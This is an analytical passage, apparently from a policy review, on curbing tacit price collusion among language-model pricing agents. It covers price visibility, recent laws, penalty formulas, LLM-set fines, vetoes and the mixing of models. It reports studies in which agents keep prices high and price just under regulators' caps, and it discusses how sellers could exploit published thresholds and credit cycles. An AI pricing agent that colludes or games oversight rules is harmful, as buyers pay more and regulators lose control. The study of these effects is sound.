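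Few firms would voluntarily hide rivals' prices from their pricing agents. When neither Gemini agent could see its rival's prices, each seller's profit fell from 33.7 to 29.7 per period. In the DeepSeek run, the seller whose agent could not see its rival's prices would have earned less than the rival whose agent could.

### When seeing rivals' prices helps buyers

Sellers also use rivals' prices to compete. An agent that doesn't know its rival's latest price cannot choose the most profitable response to it.

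In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) analyzed a mathematical model in which sellers estimate demand from noisy sales data while trying slightly different prices. Informed sellers include rivals' prices in their estimates, and "oblivious" sellers leave them out. If both sellers happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers, and an oblivious seller may wrongly conclude that buyers don't mind paying more.

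If all sellers are oblivious and experiment too little, prices can settle almost anywhere. In one simulated market, the competitive price was 1.56 and the collusive price was 2.08. Of three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. When at least one seller was informed, the market converged to the competitive price, and informed sellers earned more than oblivious ones. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller does best to use rivals' prices, and that the market is competitive when all of them do.

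These informed sellers maximize only the current period's revenue, so they cannot punish rivals or hold back to avoid a price war. The result therefore does not apply to language-model agents, which constantly wrote about rivals' reactions when they could see rivals' prices. But it does show a drawback of hiding prices from sellers that already compete. Before hiding rivals' prices, an agency should find out whether the agents in its market use them to undercut rivals or to avoid undercutting them.

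Withholding information about demand may also backfire. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) simulated two Q-learning sellers and a data service that could observe whether demand was high or low. Patient sellers earned more when the service told them nothing, and impatient sellers earned more when it told them everything. Standard theory predicts the opposite for patient sellers, because knowing demand lets them charge the right monopoly price for each level. Keppo and colleagues point out that some data reveal both demand and rivals' behavior. Records of signed leases, for example, show what other landlords charge and what tenants will pay.

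Buyers need to see prices too, and evidence from petrol stations suggests that transparency does not by itself weaken competition. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, to help drivers compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues report a consensus among researchers that prices rose and that stations colluded tacitly. Germany also publishes fuel prices but lets stations change them at any time, and publication increased competition there. The two markets differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that an agency should look at the timing of price changes before hiding prices from the public.

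As a middle course, a platform can show current prices to shoppers while refusing to give sellers bulk data or price histories. Sellers could still collect prices from the site, but it would take more effort, and the platform could limit automated visits.

### What the law restricts

The best-known legal limit on using competitors' data comes from rental housing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts the US Justice Department's allegation that landlords coordinated rents through RealPage's software, which pooled their nonpublic data. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it sets rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed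 monitor.

These terms bind only RealPage and do not stop its software from using public data. They also do not cover a landlord whose own agent reads advertised rents. Keppo and colleagues see their data-access experiment as support for the settlement's theory that shared data enables coordination. The support is indirect, because the experiment withheld rivals' past prices, which are public in many markets.

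California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, is broader. It covers any pricing algorithm that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, and it does not exempt public data. But it prohibits only using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Two shops whose separately built agents read each other's websites would not break this law merely because their prices rose. It is less clear whether two firms share an algorithm if they use the same language model with different prompts.

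New York's law, signed in October 2025, applies only to residential rents but does not require proof that landlords conspired in the usual sense. It covers software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyzes them and recommends rents or lease terms. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly use these recommendations to set rents. The law makes no exception for public data, so it could apply to a pricing agent that gathers advertised rents. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that banning recommendations based on public information violates the right to free speech.

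## Fining, correcting or vetoing high prices

Even when rivals' prices are hidden, sellers can still gain from charging too much. A regulator or platform can reduce that gain by fining sellers whose prices are too high, sending prices back for correction, or blocking them. Researchers have tried four versions of this on language-model agents, with results ranging from a large improvement to none. The designs that worked best relied on information that few real regulators have.

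### How large a penalty must be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues start from a simple condition. A penalty deters collusion if its size, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is at least as large as the gain from colluding:

λ × S ≥ C − N.

Here λ is the chance that a seller's conduct leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty, including any profit lost during a suspension. C and N are again the profits from colluding and from competing. In the pricing game, the gain at the monopoly price is 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46 per period. To cancel this gain, a regulator that caught one overcharge in ten would have to take about 115 for each period of monopoly pricing it caught, which is 3.4 times the seller's whole profit for that period. Few firms could pay this for long. The experiments avoid this by checking sellers continuously and taking smaller sums more often.

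The condition requires slightly more than the 10.5 per period that would break up collusion at a discount factor of 0.95, because it removes the whole gain from colluding instead of relying partly on the temptation to undercut.

It also has to hold at every price above the competitive one. If both sellers charge 1.60, each earns 4.96 more than under competition. That is less than half the gain at the monopoly price, but 1.60 is much easier to sustain because a seller that undercuts its rival gains at most 0.53, once. Sellers can sustain 1.60 at any discount factor above about 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the monopoly price. A rule that punishes only very high prices may therefore move sellers to a lower collusive price that is more stable.

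### A penalty that grows with the overcharge

In the economist Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of human cartels, as Garra summarizes it, fixed fines alone do not change the price that a cartel settles on in the long run. A fixed fine is the same at any collusive price, so a cartel that has decided to take the risk still does best to charge the most profitable price. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price, and lower it further if the authority multiplies them or detects collusion more often.

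Garra turned this idea into an automatic penalty. In each period, the software calculates the price index z from the two sellers' average price. It also averages z over the last 25 periods, written z̄ here. The chance of detection is then

0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, z̄ − 0.2) + 0.5 × (any rise in z since the last period),

up to a maximum of 1. It is zero for the first 24 periods, before there is enough history. The tolerance of 0.2 means that the regulator largely ignores average prices up to about 1.56.

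Each seller also builds up a stock of damages, X:

X = 0.9 × (last period's X) + 0.15 × (own price − 1.473) × (units sold).

The last part counts as zero if the seller charges 1.473 or less. Old damages shrink by a tenth each period, so half of any overcharge is gone after about 6.6 periods. If a seller holds the same price, X levels off at 1.5 times its overcharge per period. Every period, the software multiplies X by the chance of detection and subtracts the result from the seller's profit, rather than drawing fines at random.

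Agents using the P1 prompt charged 1.508 on average with this penalty, compared with 1.730 without it. The price index fell from 0.569 to 0.080, and the number of runs ending above the competitive benchmark fell from all seven to three. Under P2, where prices were already too low, the average rose from 1.398 to 1.432. The written warning in the same study left P1 prices at 1.582, so the penalty looks like the better remedy.

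However, the penalty itself gives the sellers little reason to price so close to the benchmark. Garra does not calculate what different prices earn under the rule. The following figures apply the formula and the demand equation to two sellers that hold a common price until the damages level off:

| Price charged by both sellers | Profit before the penalty | Chance of detection | Penalty | Net profit |
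|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 22.29 | 0.02 | 0 | 22.29 |
| 1.56 | 25.78 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 25.66 |
| 1.65 | 28.93 | 0.17 | 2.05 | 26.88 |
| 1.70 | 30.42 | 0.26 | 3.88 | 26.54 |
| 1.80 | 32.66 | 0.44 | 8.79 | 23.87 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 0.66 | 16.33 | 17.42 |

Sellers would now earn less at the monopoly price than by competing. But any shared price between 1.473 and about 1.84 would still earn them more than competing, and the most profitable is about 1.65. Sellers that learned perfectly from their net profits and trusted each other would settle at a price index of about 0.39, five times what Garra measured.

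The short-run feedback also discourages price cuts. Suppose both sellers have long charged 1.70 and drop to the competitive price together. Their old damages still count, and the 25-period average has barely moved, so each nets about 19.0 in the first period, down from 26.5. An agent that judged the cut by its immediate results would probably reverse it.

The agents also did not work out that anyone was penalizing them; they saw only their reduced profits. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found mainly remarks about losing sales to a cheaper rival, and false matches such as "refine". The plans most typical of P1 describe stable coordination around $1.47, so these agents still wrote about cooperating and matching each other, but at a competitive price. They mentioned price wars about 48 times per run, against 38 for untreated agents, and followed their rival's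 price changes at least as closely as before.

Chance may account for part of the result, since the fall of 0.22 is no larger than the margin of error with seven runs per condition.

Prices probably differed widely between runs. During the final periods, the penalty took 4.7 percent of profit on average under P1. Two sellers steadily charging the average price of 1.508 would pay only about 0.2 percent, so prices must have been much higher in some runs and low enough in others to offset them. For instance, three runs at about 1.69 and four at about 1.37 would roughly reproduce both the average price and the average penalty. In that case, prices in the three high runs would be close to the most profitable level for sellers under the rule, and the penalty would not explain why sellers in the other four priced below the benchmark.

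A simpler schedule would close the gap by taking nine-tenths of each seller's overcharge in every period. No common price above 1.473 would then earn sellers more than competition does. Garra's rule takes 3 percent of the overcharge at a price of 1.56, 26 percent at 1.65 and 99 percent at the monopoly price. Garra chose these settings so that the regulator would ignore small deviations, and describes them as a reasonable calibration that others could improve.

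### Fines set by another language model

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues had a language model set the fines. Their "Warden" was the same small DeepSeek model that set the prices. It read both sellers' past prices and profits and chose a fine for each, without a formula or a competitive benchmark.

The researchers tested the Warden with three prompts for the sellers: the plain instruction to maximize profit, the milder recommendation to cooperate, and the explicit order to collude. They also tested it in markets with three sellers, adjusting demand so that the competitive and monopoly prices stayed about the same.

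| Sellers' prompt | Number of sellers | Price without the Warden | Price with the Warden | Fines as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 2 | 1.669 | 1.641 | 4.2% |
| | 3 | 1.551 | 1.629 | 2.8% |
| Cooperate | 2 | 1.660 | 1.691 | 4.8% |
| | 3 | 1.684 | 1.611 | 5.4% |
| Collude | 2 | 1.782 | 1.736 | 4.1% |
| | 3 | 1.832 | 1.864 | 2.8% |

Prices fell in three comparisons and rose in three. Only the rise from 1.551 to 1.629, in a market with three sellers, exceeded its margin of error, and only slightly. One such result in six comparisons is not surprising.

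The fines were far too small to satisfy the deterrence condition. Without the Warden, two sellers told to maximize profit each earned 27.36, about 5 more than under competition. A fine of 4.2 percent of profit takes a little over 1 from each seller. The Warden would have had to take almost a fifth of their profit to cancel the gain.

It had little freedom to do so. Its prompt made low long-run prices the top priority but also included instructions to "fine the firms as little as possible" and to keep the effect of fines on profitability minimal. A fine that small is unlikely to keep prices low. The experiment therefore shows that tiny fines fail, but not whether a language model could set effective ones.

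The size of the fines may not have been the only problem. A fine that takes the same percentage of profit at every price does not change which price is most profitable. To change behavior, a fine must rise with the overcharge, or at least depend on it. Riemer and colleagues report only average fines, so the Warden may have fined competitive and collusive periods similarly. Using a stronger model would not guarantee consistent fines, and a firm contesting a fine would have no rule to cite.

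### A published ladder of sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues removed all discretion from enforcement. A file fixed before each run lists the statuses a firm can have, the evidence that changes its status, and the consequences. Two programs enforce these rules without using a language model. The first examines the market record and opens a case when its measurements cross fixed thresholds. The second applies only the steps the file allows, and writes each case and decision to a log that nobody can alter afterwards.

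The first program looks for four patterns:

- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm making most of a product
- a firm concentrating on one of its two products

A firm's first case brings a warning without a fine. If the evidence persists, the firm pays a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last step is suspension, for example for five rounds, during which the firm produces nothing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm with two clean rounds in a row earns a credit that lowers the rate of a later fine.

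Before each decision, the agent receives a notice listing its own standing, its rival's standing, the penalties it has paid and how to recover. In one run, the round 25 notice to a GPT-5 Mini firm showed that the firm was paying at the 100 percent rate and had lost $3,028.20. The notice also included an instruction to diversify across products and listed two more clean rounds as the requirement for relief.

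As in the test of the written ban, the firms choose quantities, not prices, and the grades, or tiers, reflect how far they divide two products between them. The researchers measure specialization by how unequal a firm's two outputs are. They measure concentration by the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. The tiers are easier to picture as the ratio of a firm's two outputs, which is 1.75 under competition. If both firms specialize equally, they work out as follows:

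| Tier | Output of main product relative to the other | Runs without enforcement | Runs with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | Up to 1.75 times | 0% | 0% |
| 1, mild | Up to about 2.0 | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | 2.0 to 2.8 | 17.8% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | 2.8 to 5.3 | 21.1% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | More than 5.3 | 50.0% | 5.6% |

Across 90 runs per condition, enforcement lowered the average tier from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of severe cases from 50 to 5.6 percent, far more than chance would explain. The average fell in all six combinations of models, by between 0.86 and 1.73 tiers, whereas the written ban in the same study helped only some of them.

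The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The first sanction usually took effect around round five. The programs also refused 244 requests for a suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. Fines were therefore the main penalty, and they were large. With demand and costs as in the study that the researchers set out to replicate, two firms that divide the market perfectly earn 1,800 each per round, 356 more than competing firms. The lowest fine would take 630 of the 1,800. It would cancel the gain from collusion if imposed in more than 56 percent of collusive rounds, and a 100 percent fine would cancel it if imposed in more than 20 percent.

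It is less certain that buyers gained. The enforcers measured the same things as the graders, so a firm that learned to avoid fines would automatically get a better grade. A bad grade in this game also does not always mean a high price. In the replicated study, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which counts as severe. If both firms do this with opposite products, buyers get 85 units of each at a price of 57.50. Competing firms together make 73.3 units of each at a price of 63.33, so moving the first pair to the competitive quantities would raise the price by about a tenth. Perfect market division does harm buyers, with a price of 70, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report prices, so it is unclear which kind of severe case enforcement removed.

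The published figures do not support Riemer and colleagues' statement that profits stayed above the competitive level even with enforcement. Their "profit excess" of 22 to 27 compares the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round. Without enforcement, the two firms together earned 79,829 per run, which is what competing firms would earn in 27.6 rounds. The study they replicated lasted 50 rounds. If these runs were as long, the firms earned little more than half the competitive profit even without fines, and they must have been producing far too much.

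The researchers did not report a version with the notices but no fines. Unlike the written ban, the notices gave agents the practical advice that diversifying would restore their standing. Some of the improvement may come from that advice, which would cost a firm or platform much less to provide than a system of fines.

### Correcting or vetoing a price

A regulator can also act before buyers see the price. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of oversight with two sellers that set prices repeatedly. Under passive logging, the regulator only keeps a record. Under one-time revision, it gives the agent one chance to change a price. Under a hard veto, it blocks the price. Anto and Vazquez tested all three on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini.

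The best method depended on the model, and the ranking of the methods even reversed between models. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive benchmark. Revision overcorrected DeepSeek-Chat V3, pushing its prices below the benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the benchmark under all three methods. The veto lowered the study's index of supracompetitive pricing by an estimated 0.89 and revision by an estimated 0.46, but an agency that relied on those figures would still have chosen a poor method for at least one model.

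Anto and Vazquez attribute the differences to how each agent interpreted the rule, judging from its private notes. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the regulator's cap as a target to exceed. GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a hard limit and priced just below it. Claude Sonnet 4 described the lower price as a discovery about the market. If the veto works on Claude Sonnet 4 because the agent mistakes it for a fact about demand, the effect could disappear once a firm's prompt explains the veto.

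The case of GPT-5.4 mini also shows the limit of any veto. A veto guarantees only that prices stay at or below a chosen cap, so an agent can obey it and still charge more than the competitive price if the cap is set too high.

### Size, visibility and discretion

The four designs differ in several ways at once:

| Design | Who or what decides | What the agent learns | Cost to a colluding seller |
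|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | A fixed formula | Its profit is lower | 7% of profit at 1.65, 48% at the monopoly price |
| Riemer and colleagues | A language model | Its profit is lower | About 3 to 5% of profit |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Fixed thresholds and steps | Its standing, fines and how to recover | 35 to 100% of a round's profit, or suspension |
| Anto and Vazquez | A cap | That the regulator has intervened | Loss of the chosen price |

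The clearest success and the clearest failure differ in the size of the fines. The Warden's fines took a few percent of profit and changed nothing, while fines of 35 percent or more were accompanied by a large change in behavior. The deterrence condition predicts this. But the Warden also had no fixed rule, gave no explanation and dealt with a weaker model, and any of these could explain its failure. No experiment has varied one feature at a time. Running the Warden again with fines ten times as large, or adding an explanatory notice to Garra's penalty, would be an easy way to start.

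In these experiments, the agent sees the effect of a fine because software subtracts it from the profit that the agent reads before its next decision. A real fine would go to the firm as a legal expense, perhaps months later. Unless the firm enters the fine in the agent's record, the agent sees that the high price was profitable and has no reason to change it. The firm would then have to change the prompt, the model or the price limits itself. A regulator that wants the agent to learn directly from fines should require firms to deduct each penalty from the recorded profit for the product and period that caused it.

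An agent is also more likely to understand a penalty it can see. When the rule is hidden and the damages are delayed and fade over time, the agent has to separate the penalty's effects from those of its rival's moves and demand, which the agents in Garra's study never managed to do. A notice that identifies the conduct and explains how to recover avoids this problem but makes the rule easier to exploit.

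Another choice is whether to punish a seller or only take back what it gained. *Restitution Over Deterrence* compares such measures in a fishing game, where language-model agents share a stock of fish and one greedy outsider can exhaust it within two or three rounds. When a majority vote immediately returned the offender's catch to the common stock, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, whereas social pressure did not prevent the stock from collapsing. The offender in the game is easy to identify and its catch easy to count, but taking back an overcharge requires knowing what the price should have been. One advantage over a fine is that the money can go to the buyers who paid too much.

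An agency would also need legal power to impose any of this. In the US, a penalty on high prices without proof of an agreement would require new legislation. A platform can put the rule in its terms for sellers, but may not want to, because if it takes a percentage of sales, it earns about 6 percent more when both sellers in the pricing game charge 1.70 than when they compete.

### What the regulator has to know

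The most serious objection to penalties for high prices is that the regulator must know which prices are too high. Garra could calculate the competitive price because the demand formula and costs were part of the experiment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to set their thresholds, which they adjusted in pilot runs. The Warden, the only design that clearly used no benchmark, failed.

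Riemer and colleagues object to any enforcement based only on outcomes. In a real market nobody knows the demand function, so nobody can measure exactly how far profits exceed the competitive level. Many markets also have high prices and stable shares for reasons other than collusion. A regulator that cannot tell these markets from collusive ones will either leave collusion alone or punish sellers that are competing.

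The pricing game indicates roughly how accurate a rule must be. Suppose the regulator believes each unit costs 1.00 and so expects a competitive price of 1.473.

If the true cost is 1.10, the competitive price is 1.56, and Garra's rule would do almost no harm because its tolerance happens to cover an error of that size. If the true cost is 1.20, the competitive price is 1.65, and two sellers that competed honestly would each lose 2.05 of their 20.0 profit every period. An error in the other direction lets sellers overcharge. If the true cost is 0.90, the competitive price is 1.38, but sellers could charge 1.56 and pay almost no penalty.

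Misjudging demand causes the same problem. If buyers see the two products as 20 percent more different than the regulator assumes (μ of 0.30 instead of 0.25), the competitive price is 1.55.

Stricter schedules deter collusion better but can also penalize competitive sellers. The schedule that takes nine-tenths of the overcharge makes every collusive price unprofitable when the benchmark is right. But if the benchmark is wrong and the true cost is 1.10, it takes 17 percent of the profit of sellers that charge the competitive price. Garra's tolerance avoids this by not penalizing small overcharges, which are also the easiest to sustain.

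A firm that reports its own costs to the regulator gains by overstating them. Two sellers that convinced the regulator that a unit costs 1.20 when it costs 1.00 could both charge 1.65 without penalty and earn 28.93 each instead of 22.29. The rule would be much safer where outsiders can check costs, such as a wholesale price or a published commodity price. It would also be much safer where many similar sellers operate elsewhere without pricing agents, because the regulator could compare prices.

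Checking whether sellers move together requires no cost estimate, but competition also produces this pattern. When a shared cost rises, competing sellers all raise their prices. In the pricing game, two identical sellers that compete perfectly both charge 1.473 in every period, so a test for unusually similar behavior would always flag them. The test suits the market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues better because firms there have different costs and their outputs differ under competition. The researchers expect their system of standings and sanctions to carry over to other markets, but the detectors would need to be redesigned for each one.

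### When sellers price up to the limit

Publishing the rule gives sellers fair warning and lets them challenge mistakes, but it also shows them how far they can raise prices without being flagged. Under Garra's rule, two sellers that knew the formula could both charge 1.56 without triggering the regulator's main test and keep 25.66 per period, almost a third of the gain from full collusion.

A published limit might help sellers collude. Riemer and colleagues point out that tacit collusion is normally difficult partly because there are many high prices to choose from and sellers cannot discuss which one to charge. A cap gives them an obvious price to choose. GPT-5.4 mini's habit of pricing just below the limit is consistent with using the cap this way, but it could equally come from an agent that tries to charge as much as allowed regardless of what its rival does.

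Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this among the weaknesses to test for, along with cycles that let a firm offend repeatedly at no cost. One of their conditions for regaining good standing is a sum of squared market shares of at most 0.65. If both firms specialize equally, each can meet this condition while making 3.4 times as much of one product as of the other, which counts as strong collusion on their own scale. A firm might also diversify for two rounds to earn a credit, go back to specializing, and use the credit to lower a fine. The programs granted only 30 credits in 90 runs, so the agents do not seem to have done this often. The notices they received listed the patterns to avoid but not the numerical thresholds, and an agent that knew the thresholds might have tried it.

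A regulator can keep the threshold secret, change it periodically, or make the penalty rise gradually so that sellers have no obvious price to settle on. Secrecy probably won't last, because an agent that reprices every day can test where the penalties begin. A cap at the competitive price would leave no room for collusion below it, but any error in the cost estimate would then do harm. If the regulator set the cap at 1.473 and the true cost was 1.20, sellers that had been competing would lose 36 percent of their profit.

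## Adding competitors and mixing algorithms

An agency or platform that does not know which prices are too high could still change who is in the market by bringing in a new seller, preventing a merger, or keeping the sellers from all using the same pricing agent. In one study of the pricing game, adding a third seller that did not respond to its rivals lowered the average price by 0.40. In another, the third seller was an agent of the same kind as the first two, and the average price rose by 0.20.

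### A seller that ignores its rivals

Garra added a third seller that is not a language model and draws a random price each period between 1.428 and 1.518, a narrow range around the old competitive price of 1.473. With this seller in the market, the two agents' average price fell from 1.730 to 1.325 under P1 and from 1.398 to 1.290 under P2.

Prices would have fallen even if the agents had stayed just as collusive, because the new seller lowers both the competitive price and the monopoly price. A seller's competitive mark-up rises with its share of buyers, and the newcomer cuts each agent's share under competition from 47 to 36 percent, which lowers the competitive price to 1.389. The monopoly price falls much further, from 1.925 to 1.563, because buyers who dislike the agents' prices can now turn to a seller whose price stays near 1.47, whereas before they could only go without. Under perfect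 collusion, each agent would now earn only about 1.7 more per period than under competition, compared with 11.46 more before the new seller entered.

With these benchmarks, the price fall under P1 can be roughly divided into three parts. If the agents had kept their old price index of 0.57, they would have charged 1.49 in the new market, so ordinary competitive pressure accounts for about 0.24 of the fall. Disrupted coordination could account for another 0.10, which takes the price down to the new competitive level. The remaining 0.06 is overcorrection, and all 14 runs ended below that level.

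The agents' plans offer some support for disruption. They mentioned price wars in about 11 sentences per run with the entrant, compared with 38 without it. But agents that have little to gain from high prices also have less reason to worry about a price war, and Garra acknowledges that the experiment mixes the two effects. A random seller with an unpopular product would help separate them, because it would add noise to the price record while taking few buyers.

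An entrant has much less effect if it raises its price along with the agents. If it charged 1.925, the two agents' monopoly price would fall only to about 1.77.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues added sellers that could also collude. All the sellers were patient DeepSeek agents with the same instructions. The table shows each market's overcharge relative to the two-seller competitive price, as published, and relative to that market's own competitive benchmark. Buyer surplus is calculated as if every seller charged the average price.

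| Sellers | Average price | Published overcharge | Overcharge against own benchmark | Price index | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 | 42 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 35 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 | 73 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 | 90 |

The third seller left buyers worse off, even though it gave them another product to choose from. Adding a third seller raises the monopoly price from 1.925 to 2.00, but this explains little of the increase in the prices charged. If the price index had stayed at its two-seller level, three sellers would have charged 1.83. Instead they charged exactly the monopoly price, and one agent wrote that 2.00 "aligns with competitors' pricing strategies". The round number may have helped, because three sellers can easily settle on one without talking. Repeating the experiment in a currency where the monopoly price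 is not round would test this guess.

Prices fell with four and five sellers, seemingly because the agents had trouble settling on a common price. Three sellers took an average of 208 periods to converge, and four took 542. In the four-seller run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, prices kept moving between about 1.55 and 1.65. Five sellers never converged, and in their notes the agents warned of undercutting and a "race to the bottom". But the convergence test is also harder to pass with more sellers, because every seller has to meet it. Incentives do not explain the fall in prices. The discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49, 0.56 and 0.62 with three, four and five, but the agents were instructed to use 0.95.

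With some models, even four sellers are too few to protect buyers from high prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran the four-seller market with several cheap models and found average prices of 1.91 with four Claude agents and 2.29 with four Gemini agents. Models also differ widely in two-seller markets. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in over 98 percent of rounds, while the open-source models tended to price below it.

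### A language model against a Q-learning algorithm

Keppo and colleagues also paired a DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning algorithm that had already learned to price against another Q-learner. The algorithm's pricing rule was frozen in one version and kept learning in the other. Neither pairing converged within 1,000 periods in any of ten runs. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.506 with the frozen algorithm and 1.583 with the learning one, 2 and 8 percent above the competitive level. The typical final price was therefore higher than these averages.

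Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of algorithm cannot interpret each other's signals. But collusion also breaks down between Q-learners that were trained separately. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners until they colluded and then matched them with partners from other pairs. Prices fell to around the competitive level because each algorithm had fitted its pricing rule to the rival it had trained with. Keppo and colleagues would need to pair two separately trained Q-learners to show that the difference in type matters.

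The effect may not last, either. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), the Q-learners in Calvano's original experiments learned to collude with new partners after tens of thousands of further periods. Ten thousand periods is about 27 years for a shop that reprices daily and about a week for one that reprices every minute.

### Different language models

Mixing language models of different sizes did not lower prices much. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek agent with a 14-billion-parameter one, the average price was 1.775, 21 percent above the competitive level, compared with 1.801 for two large agents. The mixed pair took 458 periods to converge, while the two large agents took 195. Both models come from the same family and learned from the same larger model, so this is a weak test of diversity. But in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues'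 quantity-setting game, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Giving the agents different goals had a larger effect. When Keppo and colleagues told one large agent to be patient and the other to consider only current profit, the average price fell to 1.619, with a price index of 0.32.

Lee tested mixing more thoroughly, using the cheapest models of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek model. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs per combination. The competitive price was 1.331 and the monopoly price 2.054. For each mixed market, the third column gives the average of the prices its models reached in single-model markets.

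| Sellers | Average price | Single-model average | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 16 |
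| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 5 |

Lee concludes that mixing models does not reduce collusion by itself, based on a profit index that averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the four GPT sellers scored as the least collusive group on this index even though they charged so much that buyers stayed away. Prices in every mixed market were lower than the average for single-model markets of the same models. The drop was large only in mixes that included GPT, and without GPT it was just 0.02 to 0.15. Mixing therefore seems to have corrected clumsy overpricing more than collusion.

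The opening price seems to matter a lot. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices fell over roughly the first 30 periods. After that, Gemini agents answered a new undercut with a price cut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents 18 percent. Markets with several Gemini sellers therefore started high and tended to settle high. With only one Gemini seller among four different models, half of the runs ended near the competitive level.

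Lee, like Keppo and colleagues, found that two different language models can keep prices high together, and that a single participant can stop a market from settling by repeatedly changing its price. Keppo and colleagues treat a market's failure to settle as a sign that collusion has broken down, but Lee's four-GPT markets had the highest prices of all even though none of them settled.

In both studies, the seller that priced slightly lower earned more, and its rival did not retaliate. Lee's DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85 and had a profit index of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model settled at about 1.75 and the smaller at about 1.80, which would earn them roughly 34 and 30 per period. A firm choosing a model for its profits would therefore avoid the one that keeps prices high. If every firm did so, Lee's market would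 have four DeepSeek sellers and a price of 1.51.

### One seller with low regret

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that a single low-regret seller can bring down prices in a large market. This seller represents a person who sets prices by hand while rivals use AI agents. In their model, N sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to produce, buyers pay up to 1, and the cheapest seller wins every sale. The agents begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can hold the price at 1.

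The argument is easiest to follow for the seller that earns least. All the sellers together earn at most 1 per period, so this one earns at most 1/N. In equilibrium it cannot earn noticeably more by changing its strategy, so it still earns at most about 1/N after switching to a low-regret one. But a fixed price p would have won the sale whenever every rival charged more than p. If that happened in more than a fraction 1/(Np) of periods, the fixed price would have earned more than 1/N, and the seller would have high regret. Rivals' prices therefore cannot be high very often. Adding up these limits over all prices shows that the average market price is at most about

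(1 + ln N)/N.

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.10 with 50. It is of the same order for any seller whose profit is in the lower half. If M sellers have low regret, no matter which ones, the limit is M/e^(M−1), which is 0.20 when M is four.

The result has two important exceptions. If the highest-earning seller is the one that switches, the price can stay close to 1. It can also stay there if the agents adapt to the switch and form a new equilibrium, however many sellers there are. Language-model agents revise their plans every period, so they may well adapt.

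Equilibrium also requires that undercutting be unprofitable, but the GPT-4 agents retaliated too weakly to ensure that. In the two-seller pricing game, a low-regret seller whose rival held its price at 1.925 would settle at 1.662, and both prices would stay above the competitive level. No one appears to have tested such a seller against language models. In the closest experiment, which paired two DeepSeek agents, having one pursue only current profit removed a little over half of the overcharge.

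### When collusion has already formed

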